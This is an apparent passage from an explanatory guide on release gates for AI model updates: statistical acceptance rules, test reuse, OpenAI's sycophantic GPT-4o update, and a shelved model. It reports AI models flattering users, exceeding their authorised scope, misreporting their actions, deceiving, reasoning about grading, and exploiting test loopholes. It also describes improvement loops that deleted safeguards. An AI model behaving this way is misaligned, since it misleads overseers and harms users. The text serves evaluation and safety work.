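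| Baseline | Exact weights of the comparison model | Run the new baseline on every item |

Saving every answer makes some of these changes cheap, but a full rerun can be expensive. Lambert estimates that in-depth runs of a modern suite of agent tests cost more than $100,000.

### NVIDIA's gate, step by step

NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* describes software that applies these ideas to a set of benchmarks.

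1. The developer runs the same benchmarks on both models and saves the result of every item.
2. A rules file lists the required benchmarks, the measure to use for each and the tolerated drop.
3. The software matches the two sets of results and looks for missing benchmarks.
4. It pairs the models' results item by item, then calculates the change in score and a 95% interval.
5. It compares each change with the tolerance and gives the benchmark a status.
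6. It combines the statuses into one verdict.

The rules sort benchmarks into tiers. These are the settings in one of NVIDIA's examples.

| Tier | Example | Tolerated drop | Can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | GPQA, a set of hard science questions | 1.0 point | Yes |
| Supporting | HumanEval | 1.5 points | Yes |
| Advisory | IFEval, a test of following instructions | Reported only | No |

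The gate can set a second, stricter limit on benchmarks where the baseline scores poorly. In the example, if the baseline scores below 20% on AIME, the candidate may not lose more than 2% of the baseline's score. With a baseline of 10%, that allows a drop of only 0.2 points. If each model attempts each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 once, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so any net loss already exceeds the ordinary 1-point limit. The stricter limit therefore matters only if the score averages several attempts.

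The verdict is GO if every critical and supporting benchmark passes. It is NO-GO if any of them exceeds its limit or is missing, so a developer can't get a model through by leaving out a test. It is INCONCLUSIVE if none fails or is missing but at least one has too little data. In strict mode, a release script can stop on NO-GO or INCONCLUSIVE. A GO lets the model proceed to other checks, such as speed and legal compliance.

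NVIDIA separates this decision from a significance test, which checks whether chance could explain a difference. A drop of 0.3 points on 100,000 items can be statistically significant and still small enough to accept, while a drop on a few hundred items can exceed the tolerance without being significant. The guide is inconsistent about how to classify a drop that exceeds the tolerance but isn't significant. Its explanation describes this as insufficient evidence, but its list of statuses reserves that label for missing item results or fewer than 10 pairs, so the drop would count as a failure.

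A 1-point tolerance is also strict for a noisy benchmark. While developing Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found a standard deviation between runs of 1.48 points on GPQA, compared with 0.25 on MATH. If the errors are normally distributed, an unchanged model would appear to lose more than 1 point on GPQA in almost a third of comparisons. Averaging several attempts per item reduces this noise, but each extra attempt takes more compute.

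### Verma's promotion gates

Verma's gates decide whether a newly trained version of a model replaces the one it started from. It must pass all of them.

| Gate | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Held-out score | The gain over the starting model exceeds the variation expected between random seeds |
| Test size | At least 500 items, and more for small differences |
| Baseline | The same script scores both models, with no substitute from a public leaderboard |
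| Reward variance | Rollouts for the same prompt still earn different rewards |
| KL distance | The policy stays below a ceiling taken from earlier stable runs |
| Format | No more than about 5% of answers or tool calls are malformed |

Verma learned that a larger test was needed when a ranking based on 36 questions changed after the test grew to 500. The reward and KL gates use measurements from training, but they can only block a model, so a high reward never makes up for a poor held-out score.

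Low entropy, meaning that the model has become nearly certain of each next token, triggers a further test. Low entropy blocks promotion only if the reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score has stopped improving, because some of Verma's runs kept improving on held-out tests with low entropy.

Verma sets the thresholds before the run, which is called pre-registration, and has a program apply them. Verma calls choosing them after seeing the results "a reward hack on yourself". A developer who did this could always find a reason to accept a tutor that had lost 3 points.

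A file stored with each model records the versions of the data, tokenizer, prompt template, scoring script and software, along with the random seeds. Verma measured a technique for speeding up text generation in which a helper proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted about 28% of the proposed tokens, but about 0.05% with a later version of the serving software. Some of the original launch settings were lost, so nobody can establish whether the new software caused the drop.

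Verma's gates require an improvement, which is reasonable because more training should make a model better. NVIDIA's gates allow a small loss, which suits compression, where a developer may want to replace a model with a copy that is almost as good and costs less to run. Both sets of thresholds are conventions.

### A worked rejection

In this invented example, Tutor A is the current release and earns an average training reward of 0.71. Tutor B has trained for longer and earns 0.78. The gate uses 500 new problems, and an answer passes only if the result is right and a panel of teachers finds no invalid step.

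| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| A fails | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

B loses 40 problems that A solved and gains 25 that A failed, so its score falls from 80% to 77%. With $b = 40$ losses, $c = 25$ gains and $n = 500$ problems, the change and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n} = -0.030, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}} = 0.0161$$

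The 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$, or −6.15 to +0.15 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the 435 problems on which the tutors agree add very little uncertainty. If each tutor had answered a different set of 500 problems, the standard error would have been 2.6 points instead of 1.6.

McNemar's test, the significance test in NVIDIA's software, looks only at the 65 problems on which the tutors differ and asks whether they could plausibly split 40 to 25 by chance:

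$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{15^2}{65} = 3.46$$

This is below 3.84, the cut-off for significance at 5%, so the test doesn't establish that B is worse. But the 3-point drop is three times the tolerance. Under NVIDIA's status definitions, the verdict is NO-GO. Under the guide's looser explanation, it would be INCONCLUSIVE, which still isn't a GO. B also fails Verma's gates because it hasn't improved on A.

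The rules disagree because they place the burden of proof differently. A developer who blocks only statistically significant losses assumes B is safe until there is evidence otherwise, so a small test makes approval easier. The tolerance rule treats the measured drop as the true one. A stricter rule would require 95% confidence that B isn't more than 1 point worse than A. If the test had 500 problems and the models' results differed on 13% of them, B would have to solve at least nine more than A to pass.

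On a test of this size, the tolerance rule can wrongly reject B or wrongly pass it. If the tutors were equally good and still differed on 13% of problems, B would fail about one time in four. If B were truly 3 points worse, it would pass about one time in eight. Rejecting B is still reasonable when A already works and a delay does little harm, but the result doesn't prove that B is worse.

Measuring a 1-point drop reliably takes far more problems. For a one-sided test at 5% with an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number is

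$$n \approx (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.13}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}000$$

With 500 problems, the same test can reliably detect only drops of about 4 points or more. At three minutes per answer, teachers would need 50 hours to mark both tutors on 500 problems and 800 hours on 8,000. A developer could use an automatic checker for most of the problems and have teachers mark a smaller sample, or accept a looser tolerance.

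### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it.

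OpenAI then weighed the positive results against the testers' misgivings and launched the update, completing the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The user trial wasn't independent of the new reward, because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had added to training. A model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well in the trial. The testers were more independent, but they couldn't block a launch. OpenAI's safety tests could, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination were mainly used to track progress, much like NVIDIA's advisory tier.

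Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

The testers' misgivings look more decisive in hindsight than they may have at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many good updates a testers' veto would block. A developer can make such a veto more precise by asking testers to compare both models without knowing which is which and deciding in advance how many objections will stop a release.

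### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's results in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the reasons in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

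Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "model laziness", or slacking off when a task became difficult. A developer who averaged scores for persistence and respect for limits might have released it. OpenAI treated respect for limits as a requirement, which fits the rule it had announced after the GPT-4o update.

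OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, in 0%. Any violation by the candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, would therefore count as a regression. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6.1 Astra's result on this test or the thresholds that it missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the company applied a fixed rule or made a judgement after seeing the results.

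No public source gives GPT-6.1 Astra's training reward either. The case shows a developer rejecting a newer model that was better in some ways, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it also earned more reward than the model it was meant to replace.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a 5.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The reported gains are on professional and everyday tasks, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than the shelved model.

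## How a release gate can fail

A release gate is an independent test only if its results don't influence the models it tests. Suppose the gate rejects a new maths tutor for losing accuracy. The developer lowers the weight on explanations and retrains, and after five rejections the sixth version passes. No training run used the gate's problems, but the developer used the five rejections to choose the sixth version's settings. The gate has become a second training signal, and the sixth version may have passed only because it happens to suit the gate's 500 problems.

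### The best of 20 equal checkpoints

A developer can be misled without changing anything in response to the gate. Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints, or copies of the model at different points, and all of them have a true accuracy of 70%. The developer scores each one on 500 problems. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} = 0.0205$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 73.8% on average, which is 3.8 points above its true score of 70%. If the gate requires a score of at least 73%, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of the 20 checkpoints will pass.

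| Equal checkpoints compared | Inflation with 500 problems | With 2,000 problems | With 8,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |

The figures in the table are for checkpoints whose errors are independent. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail the same problems, which makes the inflation smaller. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve it. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and scoring only that checkpoint on another set removes the inflation, so its expected score is 70% again.

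### Reusing the same test

Correcting for the number of candidates tested is fairly easy when the list is fixed in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the harder case, in which each new candidate depends on the results of earlier ones.

Pass-or-fail results can reveal a lot about a test's answers. In an extreme example, a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and learns only whether each set scored above half. The participant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. These combined answers would score about 64% on the test, compared with about 56% for the best single set, but would score only 50% on new questions.

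Each verdict in this example provides only one bit of information, but a hundred of them can be enough to fit the test. Developers don't submit random answers, but they can fit the test in a similar way by keeping every small edit that happens to raise the score.

Dwork and colleagues limit the damage by counting the possible histories. After $k$ pass-or-fail verdicts there are at most $2^k$ histories, so the next candidate is one of at most $2^k$ models. Combining this with a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that its score on $n$ problems is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

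$$2^k \times 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 500 problems and ten earlier verdicts, the chance of an error above 10 points is at most 9%. After 14 verdicts, the bound on that chance exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. With 8,000 problems, the chance of an error above 5 points is less than 1 in 100,000 even after 40 verdicts. These are worst-case limits, and the risk in ordinary development should be lower.

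Dwork and colleagues offer two ways to reuse a test safely. One, *Thresholdout*, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, the developer receives a score with random noise added. The noise hides the effect of any single test item, so later models can't fit individual items. The developer can make a huge number of queries, but only a limited number of them may reveal overfitting. For the tutor, the comparison requires practice problems from the same source as the gate's problems, because a score from a different training reward wouldn't be comparable.

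*SparseValidate* returns an ordinary yes or no and relies on surprising results being rare. If at most 3 of 100 verdicts are failures, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of verdicts, which can be recorded in roughly 17 bits instead of 100. A developer who submits only candidates that are very likely to pass therefore learns less from each verdict.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a remedy for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit answers to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score it releases. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80%, a submission that scores 81% is reported as 80%, and one that scores 82.7% is reported as 82%. The team can't tell which small changes helped, so it can't accumulate changes that raised the score by chance.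 With this margin, the reported score can rise at most about 50 times between 0 and 100%, however many times the team submits.

For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, while the usual leaderboard's error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five teams at one company would thus need about five times as many items as one team if each had its own Ladder history, but not if they shared one.

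Reusing a test set doesn't always cause visible harm. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real competition, its ranking was very close to the ordinary leaderboard's, and there had been little overfitting to correct. But the ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate when they attacked it. An automated system that proposes and tests hundreds of changes may behave more like the attacker than the competitors, even if nobody intends it to.

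### Sequences of small accepted changes

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tested an automated system of this kind. A language model proposed repairs to a program that answers questions about long chat histories, mostly by rewriting the program's instructions. The underlying model's weights never changed. To be accepted, a repair had to help on 50 questions and then not lower the score on 100 held-out ones. Every decision in a run used the same 100.

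Four of the five runs gained between 5 and 10 points. The fifth accepted six changes but rose only from 78% to 79%, although an intermediate version had scored 85%. The gate approved every step of this decline because it required no minimum gain. Nakajima estimates that scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so a change with no effect would pass at least half the time. The last two accepted changes fixed 5 answers and broke 5, then fixed 7 and broke 6.

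Another run accepted four changes and its score rose from 78% to 88%, so a long sequence of accepted changes isn't harmful in itself. Nakajima proposes a higher threshold, a rule for stopping when gains level off, and a final test on a third set of questions, but hasn't tested these remedies.

A gate that tolerates small losses can let them add up, even without noise. If each new tutor may be 1 point less accurate than the one it replaces, ten releases in a row can pass while accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The developer can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with one fixed older release.

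Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, use a stricter rule for accepting changes to the instructions, skills and stored notes around a fixed model. It requires the net gain to exceed the regressions:

$$\bar S_{\text{new}} - \bar S_{\text{old}} > H$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average score and $H$ is the total loss on tasks that got worse, divided by the number of all tasks. The left side already subtracts those losses from the gains, so the gains must be more than twice the losses. The rule can ignore very small changes on a task as noise. Suppose that, out of 500 problems, a new tutor solves 40 that the old one failed and fails 25 that the old one solved. The net gain is 3 percentage points and the loss is 5, so the gate rejects the new tutor. If it had solved 60 that the old one failed, the net gain would be 7 points and it would pass.

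In a test on 236 tasks in five areas of office work, the gate helped mainly by rejecting bad changes. Average accuracy was 65.8% with no changes, 66.5% with gated changes and 56.1% with ungated changes. Across several benchmarks, the gate accepted 19 changes after rerunning the tasks. On held-out tests, 15 of the new versions did better than the unedited system and four tied with it. But the paper's mathematical guarantee covers only the system's own review scores on the tasks that the gate used.

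Zhang and colleagues' main result on one benchmark also involves a choice among versions. Their reported accuracy of 80.8% comes from the last of five configurations, and the average across all five was 77.1% on the same 43 test tasks. All five beat every competing method, so selection can't explain the whole advantage.

### Errors that the gate shares with the reward

A separate scorer for the gate helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the training signal. Suppose the judge used in training accepts 10% of bad explanations, and the gate's judge also accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, the gate's judge will reject 90% of the bad explanations that the training judge accepted. If the gate's judge is a newer version of the training judge, it might accept 80% of them. Its overall error rate is the same in both cases, so the developer has to test it on bad explanations that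 the training judge accepted.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, a single model review both chose the best proposed change and decided whether to accept it. It accepted all 24. Held-out scores rose from 0.37 to 0.85, so the changes were useful overall, but accepting everything is no evidence that the gate could stop a bad change. In another benchmark, a model reviewer gave passing scores to 12 of 54 attempts that had failed to run properly. Adding a program that checks the execution rules out this error.

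Shared bias may also explain part of the gains in *Regimes*. The accepted instructions told the system to trust the evidence and avoid hedging, and a language model judged the answers. Nakajima notes that this judge may give higher scores to direct answers whether or not they are correct. The same judge scored the answers to the held-out questions, so those scores couldn't reveal this bias.

A gate can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during some reinforcement learning. The US standards institute NIST warned in 2025 that models can also find loopholes in the test tasks. When they do, a high score doesn't measure the intended ability.

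### How a redundant safeguard can disappear

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, October 2026) describes a failure that a larger test can make worse. The experiments edited the instructions around a model without training its weights, so the results apply to trained models only by analogy.

The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, the proposed change at each step was to delete one of four written safeguards, and the gate compared the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely.

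In one environment, an assistant's notes sometimes contained another user's password. One safeguard put the owner's name on every note, and a second told the assistant to check a password against the user's own records. With the main model, either safeguard alone kept misuse at or below 5%. Deleting one therefore caused new harm in only about 1.6% of the tasks where the notes contained another user's password, and a gate that tested a batch with four such tasks would detect that harm only $1 - 0.984^4 \approx 6\%$ of the time.

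The margin, as defined by So and colleagues, is the smallest number of further deletions that would push harm above 5%. In one loop, the gate checked every trap task in its batch for new harm and still accepted three deletions. The margin fell from 2 to 1, but misuse was only 2.5%. A weaker model given the same instructions misused passwords in 57.5% of runs. Two stronger models did so in at most 5%, so the reduced margin mattered mainly when a less capable model took over.

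The effect of batch size appeared in a second environment, where an agent deleted old entries from a computer system. One safeguard was an instruction to ask the owner first. The researchers made some owners not reply, so this safeguard lowered success on ordinary tasks by 15 points. All six loops kept the harm below the limit with 20-task batches, but all six lost their protection with 40-task batches.

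The gate in these loops accepted a new version only if a paired significance test showed that it solved more tasks. If the new version does better on every task where the two differ, it needs at least five such tasks to pass, because the chance of five out of five by luck is 1/32, or 3.1%, while the chance of four out of four is 6.3%. Deleting the safeguard should help on about 2.7 tasks in a batch of 20 and 5.4 in a batch of 40, since one task in ten is a trap. If the deletion never makes a task fail, the chance of reaching five is about 12% with 20 tasks and 64% with 40. With the larger batch, the test correctly detected that the system completed more tasks without the safeguard. But the test measured only success, so it counted removing the safeguard as an improvement.

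More checks for harm solved only part of the problem. With 120 extra runs per version, none of six password loops lost its protection, but five ended with a margin of 1. A better rule removed each remaining safeguard in turn from every new version, and accepted the version only if harm stayed low each time. This preserved more safeguards but lowered task success by 35 points in the clean-up environment. Forbidding changes to the one essential safeguard in that environment lowered task success by only 5 points, but a developer has to know in advance which safeguard is essential.

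The study covers only two environments, and the researchers planted most of the deletions, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Of the researchers' 177 preregistered predictions, 49 failed. For a trained model, the closest equivalent is to test it with its external filters and safety instructions switched off one at a time. The ordinary gate would show no difference between a new tutor that is safe only with the filter on and an old one that was safe without it.

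### Keeping the acceptance rule out of reach

A system that can change its own release gate can pass by loosening the gate instead of improving. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software in which the part that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance rule. Developers write the tests for a new ability before they build it. The system can make its own operating rules stricter automatically, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. The gate also rejects a change if all of the tests are old, which partly guards against test reuse.

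Soni checked the logic of the self-improvement gate on all 72 inputs of a small simplified model. The same check caught five deliberately broken versions of the gate. In one run with a real language model, accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one candidate that only raised the model's confidence and another that lowered accuracy. Soni acknowledges that the project graded its own results. The results show that the gate followed its rules in these cases, but a gate that follows its rules can still use bad tests.

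### The cost of an over-strict gate

Strict gates also reject real improvements. So and colleagues measured both kinds of error on batches of 40 tasks.

| Acceptance rule | Accepts a true 7.5-point gain (%) | Accepts deletion of a redundant safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 96 | 63 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 8 | 5 |
| Paired test at the 20% level | 54 | 17 |

The paired test at the 5% level rejects most true gains of 7.5 points, because such a gain is only three tasks out of 40 and the test requires a difference of at least five. A developer would need 12 or 13 attempts on average to get such an improvement accepted. Retrying until something passes is unreliable, because a useless change could have up to a 49% chance of passing at least once in 13 attempts.

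The usual answer is to test on a larger batch of tasks. With about 90 tasks, the strict test would accept the 7.5-point gain about 80% of the time, if the change never makes a task fail. But a larger batch would also make the test more likely to accept the small gains that come from deleting a safeguard. The developer therefore needs separate rules for performance and safety.

A strict release gate does more harm when the current tutor has a serious fault, because rejecting the repair leaves students with that fault. In that case, the developer may reasonably accept weaker evidence about whether the repair causes small losses elsewhere.

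### Who may change the gate, and when

The team that trains the candidate has the strongest reason to loosen the gate, so someone else should control the thresholds and the test items. That person can tell the team which broad area failed without revealing the individual problems. They should also count every verdict, including those on abandoned candidates, because each one makes the test less independent of the team's choices. A developer can keep one set of problems for daily work, a second for release decisions and a third only for major releases.

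Any change to the gate should apply only to later candidates, for the same reason that Verma sets thresholds before a run. Tightening the gate needs the same approval as loosening it, because an owner who adds a rule after every incident could end up with a gate that almost no candidate passes.

A broken test item is an exception, because waiting to fix it would mean deciding with a known error. The owner should correct it before finding out which model benefits, then rescore both models. The owner can also occasionally test a few rejected candidates on a larger, unused set of problems. If most of them turn out to be better than the models that stayed in use, the gate is too strict.
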